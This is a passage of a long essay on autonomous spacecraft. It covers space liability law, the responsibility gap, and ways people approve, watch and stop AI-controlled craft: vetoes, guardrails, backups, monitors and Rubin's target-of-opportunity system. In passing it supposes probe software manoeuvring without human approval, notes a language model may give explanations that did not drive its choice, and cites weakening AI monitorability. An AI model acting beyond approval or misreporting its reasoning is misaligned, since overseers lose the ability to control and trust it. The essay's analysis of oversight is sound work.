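| Moral responsibility | A blameworthy choice | A person, or perhaps an organisation | Blame, and sometimes punishment |

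Lawyers disagree about how liability relates to State responsibility. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, follows the UN's International Law Commission in linking responsibility to unlawful acts and liability to lawful ones. Stephan Hobe, a contributor to Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, describes liability as the consequence of an unlawful act. According to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, the Outer Space Treaty leaves the relationship unclear.

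### The Liability Convention

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention, 1972) makes the launching State pay. A launching State is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. When several States launch an object together, a victim may claim the full amount from any of them.

The standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs. A launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was careless. It is liable for damage in space to another State's spacecraft only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible. Chatzipanagiotis explains the difference on the grounds that people on the ground did not choose to take part in a hazardous activity, while two States with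 spacecraft took similar risks.

An AI might decide that a new spacecraft was needed, order it and buy the launch. This would raise a new problem, because the Convention does not define "procure". A working group considered the problem in the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study that does not represent the institute's formal position. The group doubts that victims would have no one to claim from, since they could still identify at least one launching State, such as the one that registered the craft.

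A State has a year from the damage, or from identifying the launching State, to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If a year of negotiation doesn't settle the claim, either side can request a three-member commission. Appointing the members can take six months and the decision another year, so a claim may take three and a half years. The decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound, and is otherwise a recommendation.

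### A collision that nobody ordered

Suppose a Californian company keeps a probe waiting near L2. In 2032 its software selects a newly discovered interstellar object and, without human approval, sends the probe back past the Earth to change direction. The probe hits and destroys a $300 million Japanese weather satellite about 36,000 km above the Earth.

The United States is a launching State because the rocket took off from Florida. The software does not change this, since the Liability Convention treats component parts as part of a space object, and Chatzipanagiotis considers software a component. Japan could claim for the satellite. It is unclear whether it could also claim for worse weather forecasts, because the Convention defines damage as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property.

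Japan would then have to prove fault, which the Convention does not define. Li (2025) explains in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the drafters deliberately set no standard of care because accidents in space seemed unlikely and arguing over one would have delayed the treaty. The law firm CMS mentions a 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and a defunct military one. A claim over that collision could have clarified what fault means, but no government is known to have brought one.

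Chatzipanagiotis derives a definition of fault from the word's ordinary meaning and the treaty's purpose. A State is at fault if it did not act reasonably and appropriately in the circumstances to prevent the damage. By this definition, a State can be at fault even if no person chose the manoeuvre, because people decided earlier how to build, test, limit and supervise the software.

The operator is the party most likely to be at fault. The company may have relied on a single source of tracking data, skipped a software update or left its staff no way to stop a departure. The United States would be responsible for these failures under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

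The developer may instead be at fault, for example because it trained the software on data that left out geostationary satellites. If the developer is German, the United States might deny responsibility for it, and Germany would owe nothing under the Liability Convention because it did not launch the probe. Japan's best argument would be that the American company should have tested the software it bought. The working group disagreed on a related question under the Outer Space Treaty. One member thought the developer's State could be responsible for the software, since it may be the only State able to supervise updates. Others assigned responsibility to the State that operates the craft.

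The American government itself could also be at fault. States have a duty of due diligence, which requires more care for riskier activities but does not oblige them to prevent every accident. No American agency has to examine how a probe chooses its target, so Japan could argue that the United States had failed in this duty.

Chatzipanagiotis suggests judging what was reasonable by comparing the software with a careful person operating a conventional craft. If that person would most likely have avoided the collision, there was fault. This is only a minimum standard, because software can do some things better than any human.

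American courts sometimes use a more numerical test, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the software accepted a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the $300 million satellite, an expected loss of $60,000, when a safer route would have cost $10,000. A careful operator would have taken the safer route. If the only alternative was to miss the interstellar object, the result would depend on how much the visit was worth, and the company would be weighing its own scientific priorities against somebody else's satellite.

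### Fault and foreseeability

Carelessness leads to liability only if it caused the damage and the damage was foreseeable. Chatzipanagiotis expects some claims to fail on foreseeability, because a company may be unable to predict what self-learning software will do.

How serious this problem is depends on what the company has to foresee. Anyone who lets a probe fly past the Earth can foresee that it might hit a satellite, even if nobody could have predicted that the software would choose that object and that route. A commission that required only the general kind of accident to be foreseeable would rarely excuse the company. If it required the particular choice to be foreseeable, companies would benefit from using software they did not understand.

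The satellite's operator may have been careless too. As CMS notes, no binding standard determines which craft should move first. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) reports that a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb craft came dangerously close to colliding in 2021, although both companies' automated systems had detected the danger. If two autonomous craft each wait for the other to move, each operator can blame the other's software.

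### What Japan would have to prove

| Japan's claim | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe hit the satellite | Tracking data and the last signals from both craft | Tracking networks and both operators |
| The United States is a launching State | Launch licence and register of space objects | Public authorities |
| The company or the government was careless | Test results, reports of known faults, the developer's warnings, licensing files | The company, the developer and the US government |
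| The carelessness caused the collision | The software as it was that day, with the data it received | The company |

Japan could obtain tracking data without the company's help, but the company would hold most of the evidence of its carelessness. The Liability Convention does not require the United States to hand over that evidence.

If Japan's complaint is that the company used old tracking data, its experts would have to run the software again with current data to prove causation. If the simulated probe still took the same route, the old data did not cause the collision. A program that makes random choices would need many runs. If 90 of 100 runs with old data ended in a collision, but only 5 of 100 with current data did, the old data would account for about 94% of the collisions in the first set. These runs would prove little if the software had learned during the flight and the company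 had not saved the latest version.

Fragments could cause further damage. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) explains that it is hard to trace one of millions of pieces of debris to a particular craft. Kerr's *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)* says it is also unsettled whether a fragment still counts as part of the original space object. If Indian experts could show that a fragment from this collision had damaged an Indian satellite, and either the United States or Japan had been at fault, India could claim the full amount from either country. The two would then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody could establish the shares.

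### If debris falls on a town

Now suppose the software brings the probe too close to the Earth. The probe breaks up in the atmosphere, and pieces destroy houses in a Mexican town. Mexico would have to show only that an American space object caused the damage. It would not matter whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose the course. The compensation should put the victims in the position they would have been in without the accident, and Hobe notes that there is in principle no upper limit.

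The cause of a failure matters little in a claim for damage. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and did not have to prove why the satellite had failed. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

The software could still matter after the United States had paid Mexico, because the government might try to recover the money from the company, and the company from the developer. The developer's contract could prevent the company's claim. The working group quotes software suppliers that disclaim all liability for their AI's output.

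The software might also affect the American defence. A launching State can reduce its absolute liability by proving gross negligence on the claimant's side, but it loses this defence if the activity that caused the damage broke international law. The United States could therefore lose it by failing to supervise the probe. If the town were in Texas, its American residents would have to rely on American law, because the Convention does not cover nationals of the launching State.

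### When a State has broken a rule

The United States might have to compensate Mexico even if it had breached no obligation. In the collision case, Japan might get no compensation because it could not prove that carelessness caused the collision, but it might still show that the United States had breached its obligation to act with due regard for Japanese interests.

In *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, Massingham and Stephens describe a more serious possibility, that a malfunctioning private craft could in theory draw its State into an armed conflict. International law normally treats a private group's use of force as a State's only if the State had effective control over it, but the Outer Space Treaty seems to set a lower threshold for companies in space. They argue that a genuine mistake might not count as a use of force. They found no State practice on whether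 an autonomous craft's actions count as those of a State.

### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle who was to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a machine learns its own rules as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control the particular acts that result.
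3. Neither is therefore responsible for those acts.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a "responsibility gap".

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, neither a programmer who warned users about a weapon's limits nor an officer who could not control its choice of target is to blame for that choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. This last step is harder to apply to a scientific probe, which is more likely to destroy property than to kill anyone, though debris falling on a town could do both.

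Premise 2 is doubtful for many spacecraft because, before launch, engineers can stop the software from learning any further, test that version and limit where the spacecraft may fly. The premise is more plausible for a system whose priorities change with experience, as those of the JW-ASTClaw solar telescope might.

Critics usually reject premise 1. A person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they could not predict which child. Similarly, a company that chooses to give unpredictable software control of a probe's engine accepts the risk of what the software may do, including causing a collision on a route the company did not choose.

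This reply works well if the risk was unreasonable. But a company might test the software thoroughly, set strict limits and commission an independent review, and the probe might still find a dangerous route nobody had imagined. The company would then have taken a reasonable risk and been unlucky. Defenders of the argument would call this a responsibility gap, while critics would compare it to the failure of a well-made valve, for which people accept compensation without blaming anyone.

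Unlike a valve, a probe that weighs a visit to a comet against the danger to a satellite applies priorities that people gave it or allowed it to learn. Those people can be to blame for the priorities even if they could not foresee the manoeuvre.

Blame may still be hard to assign when hundreds of people worked on a probe and each made a small, defensible decision. Massingham and Stephens suggest exploring a form of "team" responsibility that would exist alongside State responsibility and avoid blaming individuals. This could leave nobody on the team feeling answerable.

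### Proposals for reform

Li and the working group both start from the difficulty of predicting what AI will do, but reach opposite conclusions about strict liability. Li would relax it for damage on the ground. A State would be absolutely liable for such damage by an AI-controlled craft only if the AI had not been properly certified for use in space. Otherwise, the victim's State would have to prove a breach of new standards of care, which would be stricter for more autonomous craft. Absolute liability would stay as it is until these standards were widely accepted. Li would also widen the definition of "launching State" to include States and companies that control the AI.

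The main objection is that this would shift the risk from those who launch spacecraft to the people on the ground. Families in the Mexican town would depend on their government finding a fault in software it had never seen. Li argues that information about space accidents is now easier to get, citing spaceflight websites and announcements about accident investigations, but these are unlikely to include the test results or training data that Mexico would need. An amendment would also bind only the States that accepted it, and Chatzipanagiotis considers new binding rules unrealistic because States are reluctant even to discuss them.

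The working group recommends removing the need to prove fault by modelling rules for space transport on the Montreal Convention of 1999. Under that convention, a passenger injured on an aircraft has to prove only that an accident caused the injury. The convention covers an airline's passengers, baggage and cargo, so it is an awkward model for a collision between two spacecraft.

Chatzipanagiotis objects that absolute liability is meant to protect States that are not involved in space activities, a reason that does not apply when both sides have spacecraft. If each State were strictly liable for the other's loss, the United States would pay for the satellite and Japan for the probe, however careful either had been. Applying strict liability only to autonomous craft would avoid this. But companies could escape strict liability by calling their craft automated rather than autonomous, or by having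 someone approve every decision without reading it.

Technical standards would make fault easier to judge without changing the treaty. In Bratu and colleagues' collection, Gabriele Redigonda proposes measuring a State's diligence against the UN's 2019 guidelines and using tracking data as evidence of compliance. The working group had found no technical standards specifically for AI in space by 2024. It recommends a general report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which covers using conventional safety systems to protect equipment controlled by AI.

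Standards cover only known dangers, so a company that met all of them might avoid liability for a new kind of failure. Chatzipanagiotis prefers standards that set a result, such as a maximum collision risk, and leave the method to engineers. Such results can be hard to verify, since showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a collision.

The working group proposes a compensation system based on a maritime treaty about hazardous cargo. Operators would have to carry insurance, and an international fund would cover damage beyond it. Lulu Makapela, another contributor to *Space Liability*, warns that insurance costs can keep newcomers out, particularly in developing countries. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they could not tell from a few flights whether the chance of destroying a $300 million satellite was closer to 1 in 10,000 or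 1 in 100. The expected loss is $30,000 in the first case and $3 million in the second. Chatzipanagiotis puts more weight on satellite owners insuring their own craft. Owners could then be paid without proving fault, but they would bear the cost of other people's experiments.

The working group also recommends decision logs, which would help supply the evidence Japan lacks. But a log can record what the software received and did without explaining why, and a language model may generate a plausible explanation that did not determine its choice. The company would also control the log, unless it was lost with the probe. If a missing log counted as evidence of fault, companies would have a reason to send a copy to Earth before each manoeuvre.

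Governments can require insurance and logs for a licence without a new treaty. Even with both, Japan would have to prove fault in a claim against the United States.

| Proposal | What Japan would have to prove after the collision |
|---|---|
| Li's revision | That a breach of the new standards of care caused the collision |
| Strict liability for autonomous craft | That the probe was autonomous and caused the damage |
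| Technical standards | Fault and causation, with a published standard to measure fault against |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | Fault and causation, unless the fund paid without them |
| Insurance of its own satellite | Only that its policy covered the loss |
| Decision logs | Fault and causation, with better evidence |

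## Where people can approve, watch and stop

Liability rules apply after an accident. To prevent one, people can approve a machine's decision before it takes effect, watch the machine and stop it, or set limits in advance. Their options depend mainly on how much time a decision allows.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system observes its situation, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define three arrangements. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop receives updates and gives guidance while the system acts, and can normally stop it. When people are out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. Hobbs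 and Li recommend approval for decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision where a person could not keep up. They would leave people out of the loop where regular contact is impossible.

Other papers define these terms differently. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses "in the loop" only for uninterrupted physical control, which nobody could have over a probe at Jupiter. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats a person who must approve every output as part of the process, and uses "oversight" only for someone outside the process who can prevent or override its outputs. By that definition, an approver who always says yes provides no oversight.

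*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a finer scale, with ten levels. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes another for spacecraft, with six levels numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0, a craft can do nothing on its own except go into safe mode. At Level 3, it can deal with faults and risks without asking but must submit mission-wide plans for approval. At Level 4, it carries out such plans and reports the results. At Level 5, it also sets the mission's parameters, and people check on it only occasionally.

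A probe that chose its own comet and set off for it would be at Level 4 or above. But the software that chooses the comet could instead run in a control room and send commands to a craft with almost no autonomy. Baker and Phillips rate ground systems on a separate scale, and they note that engineers can test and adjust software on the ground faster than software on a satellite. Staff could also disconnect the ground software without a radio link.

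### Meaningful human control

Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions a system must meet for people to really control it. They had autonomous weapons in mind but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. A system can fail this test while giving correct answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background.

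The trial filter that rejected comet C/2001 Q4 for Comet Interceptor had a similar flaw, because it judged flyby speed by the direction of the comet's orbit. Developers could check for this kind of error by testing the software on comets whose flyby speed differs from what the direction of their orbit suggests.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that a probe's software misjudges faint comets but assumes that the mission's managers will check its choice. The managers accept responsibility for the choice but believe the software is reliable. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

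Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control at a distance in time and space, but doubt that current military procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapons. For a comet probe, a well-informed decision made months ahead could give people more control than a hurried approval in the final minute.

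Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good, because it may faithfully carry out bad aims. It also leaves open whose reasons count.

### When there is too little time to ask

Engineers often justify autonomy by pointing to communication delays. A delay rules out human approval only if the decision can't wait for it:

T < t_data + t_review + t_command

Here T is the time before the action must begin, t_data is the time the information takes to reach people, t_review is the time they need to decide, and t_command is the time their answer takes to reach the craft.

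A gamma-ray burst leaves only seconds to respond. No astronomer could have reviewed one that quickly, even though NASA's Swift satellite orbited only a few hundred kilometres up and signals took milliseconds to reach it.

People can still decide what telescopes observe next. GRANDMA is a network of telescopes that observe the afterglows of bursts. Under its *Responsibilities of the Shifter (FA) & Weekly Coordinator*, the person on shift judges whether a burst is interesting and triggers suitable telescopes. At Lowell Observatory in Arizona, astronomers who want to interrupt another team's observations phone the control room.

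An interstellar object leaves much more time, usually 60 to 360 days if Rubin finds it on its way in. If a committee takes three days to decide, the probe has three fewer days to shift its path. A 60-day flight would then need about 5% more delta-v, and a 360-day flight less than 1% more, by a simple formula that ignores gravity. An extra 5% could put a target out of reach, and a craft near L2 can leave on little fuel only at certain times, so the committee should study likely targets and agree on its criteria in advance. But it doesn't need to hand the decision to software, and the ten-second round trip for a signal to L2 makes no difference.

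During a distant encounter, a spacecraft may pass its target before people on Earth can reply. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) studied a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where sending a message to Earth and receiving the reply would take about eight hours. In one scenario, software detects a plume erupting from Triton while the craft is mapping the surface. The software then has to point the cameras at the plume and rearrange the mapping before the craft has flown past.

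People would do their work before and after the flyby. Scientists would first list their goals, possibly more than the craft could achieve, and rank them so that the software could drop the lowest-ranked ones if time ran short. A quick simulation would give a rough idea of the result, and detailed simulations would then show how the plan might turn out in many cases. The team would look for groups of bad outcomes, change the goals or constraints, and repeat the process before sending anything to the craft. After the flyby, the team would reconstruct what the software had done.

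The scientists would not be involved when the plume appeared, but they would have decided beforehand how much a plume mattered compared with a complete map. Delay therefore justifies letting software react to the plume, but not letting it decide to go to Neptune.

The table applies the same reasoning to other decisions. The times are approximate, and the last column is a judgement.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of an error | Reversible? | Who could decide |
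|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a telescope to a gamma-ray burst | Seconds | Minutes of observing time, or a missed burst | The telescope can turn back, but the burst fades | Software, using criteria set by people |
| Interrupt a survey for a slower event | Minutes to days | Hours of observing time | Mostly | Software, with a person able to cancel |
| Judge that an object merits a probe | Weeks to months | A poor target for the only probe | Until departure | A committee, advised by software |
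| Order a standby craft to depart | Days to weeks | The mission's cost and any better target that appears later | Rarely, once the craft has used its propellant | A named person or committee |
| Destroy a rocket that is off course | Seconds | A healthy rocket, or lives on the ground | No | Software, within boundaries set by people |
| Respond to a fault far from Earth | Minutes to hours | The craft | Sometimes | Software first, then people |
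| Change observations during a distant flyby | Seconds to minutes | Missed observations | No | Software, using priorities ranked by people |

Destroying a rocket cannot be undone, but there are good reasons to let software do it, because there is no time to ask a person and engineers can define the boundary exactly before launch. Neither reason applies to a standby probe, since there is time to ask and nobody can write an exact rule for which object is worth its only visit.

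### How Rubin interrupts its survey

The Rubin Observatory already combines automatic decisions with human supervision in its system for observing targets of opportunity, which will take up 3% of its ten-year survey. Sean Patrick MacBride of the University of Zurich and colleagues describe the system in *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations*.

Other experiments send alerts about events such as gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes or neutron stars. A program compares each alert with criteria that astronomers proposed and a committee adopted. If the alert meets the criteria, the program adds it to a database that the telescope's scheduler reads. The scheduler then interrupts the survey and follows a strategy written for that type of event. The observatory also plans to respond to potentially dangerous asteroids,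 but in July 2026 it was still waiting for a suitable stream of machine-readable alerts.

*ToO Advisory Board Charge* (Blum, 2025) describes a round-the-clock role for an observer who makes trigger decisions in real time. Members of an advisory board hear immediately about every automatic trigger and can advise the observer to change or cancel the observations. They can also recommend following up an event that fell below the trigger threshold. Rubin Observatory chose the board's 11 members from more than 40 nominations.

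In the days or weeks after an event, the board reviews how the observations went. It also reviews events that triggered no observations and considers whether to widen the criteria. Without this second review, people might not notice that the criteria were too strict, because an ignored event does not appear in the telescope's schedule.

The team tested the whole chain on the night of 6 July 2025 with a simulated gravitational-wave event. The alert reached the database in two seconds. The scheduler processed it nine minutes later, shortly after staff enabled the right configuration, and the telescope began observing 100 seconds after that. The new observations interrupted the planned ones without human intervention, but people had injected the alert and enabled the configuration. They had also deliberately let the next set of exposures go ahead so that they could check the new ones first.

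A week later the team used the system on 3I/ATLAS. No standard criteria covered an interstellar comet, so a group of experts decided to observe it and planned how to measure its colours and rotation. The scheduler again did not clear its queue at once, mainly so that staff could check the request. Observations began half an hour after the alert.

The telescope detected the comet in all five available filters, but the scheduler made two errors. It cycled through the filters four times instead of finishing with each one before moving to the next, which wasted about 22 minutes. It also used four pointings, only one of which covered the comet. Checking the request did not prevent these errors because they arose when the scheduler carried it out.

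At the next event, people easily approved the observation but could not check everything it produced. On 25 July 2025, detectors recorded S250725j, probably a collision between two black holes. It met the criteria, but the experts discussed it before triggering the telescope. Even after removing obvious errors, the software found about 25,000 candidates per visit (one pointing of the telescope). At ten seconds each, one person would need about 69 hours to check a single visit. Many candidates were false because the software had trouble aligning images of a crowded region near the plane of the Milky Way. The team gave up on checking them all and instead looked at candidates other teams had already reported.

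In November 2025, people pursued an event that the automatic criteria would have rejected. At least one of the objects in the collision S251112cm seemed to be lighter than the Sun, which would be hard to explain with the ordinary collapse of a star. The detectors could only place the collision within 1,220 square degrees of sky, about 6,000 times the area of the full Moon. The advisory board still recommended observing it because it was unusual and relatively close, at about 300 million light-years. The program that checks alerts was not running at the time, and staff submitted the alert by hand.

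Rubin covered about 850 square degrees in each of two filters in three hours, the deepest search of such a large area for light from a gravitational-wave event. The team reported several candidates, and analysis continues. The decision to search shows that people can recognise a reason to act that the criteria leave out, but with no confirmed source reported, it doesn't yet show that they were right.

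| Event | From the event or its discovery to the alert's submission | From submission to first observation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated event | Not applicable | 11 minutes |
| 3I/ATLAS | About 12 days | 30 minutes |
| S250725j | Almost 4 days | 12 minutes |
| S251112cm | 2.4 days | 56 minutes |

Each alert reached the database within about three seconds. Nearly all the waiting happened at other steps, so faster software would probably have saved little time. The long waits included more than human deliberation, because engineers were still commissioning the telescope and had other work to do.

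### Who has the authority

The lessons MacBride and colleagues draw would apply equally to a probe. During the early events, many people had useful expertise, but no single person or group had the authority to decide what to do. MacBride and colleagues recommend marking each decision in the workflow, naming the person or machine that makes it, and granting the necessary authority. This should make decisions consistent and let others establish later who decided what.

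The observatory's documents don't yet agree on who makes one such decision. Blum's charge lets the board recommend observing an event that falls below the threshold, but leaves the decision to the observer. MacBride and colleagues give the board authority over non-standard targets. At a telescope, a phone call can settle the matter, but the owners of a standby probe should settle it before launch, because a disagreement could last longer than the opportunity to depart.

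The team also wants to be able to start observations that the criteria don't cover and stop those that have succeeded or came from a false alert. To know when to stop, the team must define success, for example as detecting the object in one filter or covering 90% of the search area. In the early events, the only visible notice to telescope staff was an automated message in a chat channel, so the observatory is developing an alarm and a preview of the planned observations.

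Finally, the team recommends regular rehearsals with simulated alerts, particularly in quiet periods. These would matter even more for a standby probe, whose staff might wait years for a real target. ESA's practice of choosing targets from real comets could become a full rehearsal if it included the person who would authorise the departure.

### Approval and habit

The simplest safeguard for a standby craft is to require a person's approval before it leaves. The craft could hold most of its propellant behind a lock that opens only with a code from Earth, and near L2 it would have time to wait for that code.

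The main weakness is that people can approve recommendations out of habit. Suppose software recommends 200 telescope interruptions a year, ten of them mistaken, and a careful reviewer would catch nine of the ten. A tired or complacent reviewer who examines only one recommendation in five would catch about two. Either way, the records will show a human approval for every interruption that went ahead.

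Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation. Hobbs and Li report that people usually start by assuming automation is perfect, and may rely on it more when they have too much work. A single mistake can quickly destroy their trust, and frequent false alarms can lead them to switch the system off. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system and stay alert to overreliance on it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention spacecraft, and even where the Act applies, a legal duty to stay alert won't help a reviewer with too many cases.

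A committee that sends one probe won't tire of approving departures, but it may have stopped questioning the software after watching it rank comets sensibly for years. Members could write down their own choice before they see the software's. The agency could also plant a few bad recommendations during rehearsals and count how many the committee catches. The test works only if members can't tell which recommendations are planted.

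### A limited time to object

With a timed veto, the software announces what it will do and goes ahead unless somebody objects. This suits actions that shouldn't be delayed because nobody is available to approve them. The time allowed has to include the signal delay in both directions. If a craft near Neptune announces a manoeuvre 24 hours ahead, people have about 16 hours to object, because the message and the veto each take four hours to arrive.

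A veto's weakness is that silence counts as consent. Silence may mean that everyone agreed, that everyone assumed somebody else was checking, or that the radio failed. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of reading a message in time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, provided their reasons for missing it are independent. They may not be independent on a public holiday, when all three could be away.

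Whether the software should act when nobody answers depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a mistaken departure loses 100 points and delaying a good one until somebody answers loses two. Leaving without an answer is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below about 2%. If nobody answers, a spacecraft should therefore normally put off a departure, but it should usually go ahead with a manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

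### Limits on propellant and targets

People can also restrict what the software can do. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes "guardrails", programs placed between the software that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out. A guardrail passes safe commands through and changes or replaces unsafe ones. It enforces hard limits that the craft must never break, such as an area it may not enter, and soft limits that it may break if there is no alternative.

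Some guardrails compare a quantity, such as the remaining propellant, with a fixed limit. Others calculate where the craft is heading and check whether it will stay within its limits. A craft waiting near L2 would need both. Comet Interceptor needs little delta-v to hold its unstable orbit there, but a small push can also send it away. Even a small yearly propellant allowance would not, on its own, stop the software from moving the craft out of that orbit.

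Guardrails can be too cautious. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a guardrail that can access only the intended waypoints, not the commands to the thrusters or wheels, tends to intervene unnecessarily and can enforce fewer kinds of limit. On a standby probe, an overcautious guardrail could block departure until the comet was out of reach.

A limit on targets has a different weakness. A rule that allows only comets within Comet Interceptor's limits on distance and flyby speed would prevent an impossible or reckless flight, but the software could still choose the least interesting comet that met those conditions.

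### Simple backups and independent checks

If the main software behaves badly, the craft can switch to simpler rules. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery guardrail, which only prevents a particular danger, from a reversionary one, which hands control to a simpler program that can finish the job. The JW-ASTClaw solar telescope has a reversionary backup, an older rule-based system that takes over if its language models fail.

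The obvious simple backup rule for a standby probe is to stay where it is. A probe approaching a comet will fly past whether or not its software works, so its backup needs to be able to complete at least a basic flyby. The backup may also have to take over when the craft is already spinning or off course, so engineers have to test the handover as well as the backup itself.

The best-known independent check overrides people rather than software. On American F-16 fighters, a system called Auto GCAS predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control from the pilot, levels the wings and pulls up sharply. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots, according to Hobbs and Li. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to understand fully, and it acts later than a pilot normally would, so it rarely gets in the way. Simple, well-understood software could override a complicated neural network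 in the same way. However, Auto GCAS works because hitting the ground is easy to define, and there is no equally clear definition of choosing the wrong comet.

A check can also estimate whether the main software is about to perform badly. Hobbs and colleagues tested one, called BetterNet, with data from a small satellite. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet, a statistical model, used activity inside the network to predict whether the network would meet both requirements. Its prediction began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so BetterNet would have given almost six minutes' warning.

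This result is promising, but it comes from a single case. The network had missed its pointing target because it was correctly turning away from the Sun, so BetterNet predicted a sensible compromise, not a malfunction. The situation also resembled the simulations used to build BetterNet, so the test gives little evidence of how BetterNet would perform in unfamiliar situations. Hobbs and colleagues have left a full analysis of their guardrails' performance to a later paper.

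More capable software may be harder to check. Current AI models can be hard to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. An independent check on a spacecraft should therefore not rely only on the main software's reports on its own activity.

### Trial runs and records

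Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust autonomous software because it hasn't been tested enough, and their distrust keeps it from being tested more. To close the gap, Hobbs and colleagues propose testing the software in stages, first in simple simulations, then on the real processor, then with real hardware and finally in flight. At each stage, the software's decisions should affect what it faces next.

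The satellite team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with other flight hardware. The processor tests revealed that pointing commands were being calculated incorrectly and that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Either problem could have spoiled the short flight test.

An agency could also gain experience by running the software in shadow mode, comparing its choices with a committee's without acting on them. This works better for choosing a comet than for flying, because the software's choices don't affect which comets appear. At 14 new comets a year, five years would give 70 cases. Even if the software made no serious mistakes in them, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 4%. The comparison would also assume that the committee was right whenever the two disagreed.

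Decision logs let people check afterwards what the software did and why. For the imaginary Neptune mission, Castano and colleagues wanted displays that would relate each decision to the scientists' goals, the condition of the craft and what the software had detected. They tested mock-ups with spacecraft operators at JPL.

Engineers can find it hard to reconstruct a decision, because the software may have acted on data that the craft has not yet sent. The software's decisions can also hide a fault. If a camera resets and the software rearranges the observations, the results may look normal while the camera gets worse, so engineers need a record of the reset as well as the results. A log cannot help a mission that has already flown past its target, though it may improve the next one.

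### Reviews that agencies already hold

Agencies already have rules for checking dangerous or expensive software, but few cover its choice of goals. Hobbs and Li list standards for aircraft and military systems. Civil aircraft electronics can have no more than about one catastrophic fault in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by flying would take around three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without such a fault, so engineers rely on evidence about how they designed, built and tested the software. For learned controllers, Hobbs and Li expect certification to depend on guardrails in the near term, because nobody can yet prove enough about the neural networks themselves.

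The American military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classes a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, the same category as a death. The accidental loss of a probe would easily meet that threshold. A flight to the wrong comet might not count as an accident, because every part of the craft would have worked.

NASA's projects also have to pass key decision points, at which a senior official decides whether work can continue to the next phase. These cover a mission from its early design to its end, but there is no standard one for approving a target found years after launch. The closest match is the critical event readiness review, which NASA holds before a manoeuvre or other event on which a mission depends. The reviewers ask whether the craft and its team are ready, but before a standby probe departed, they would also have to ask whether the object was worth the probe's only visit.

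## Decisions that cannot be taken back

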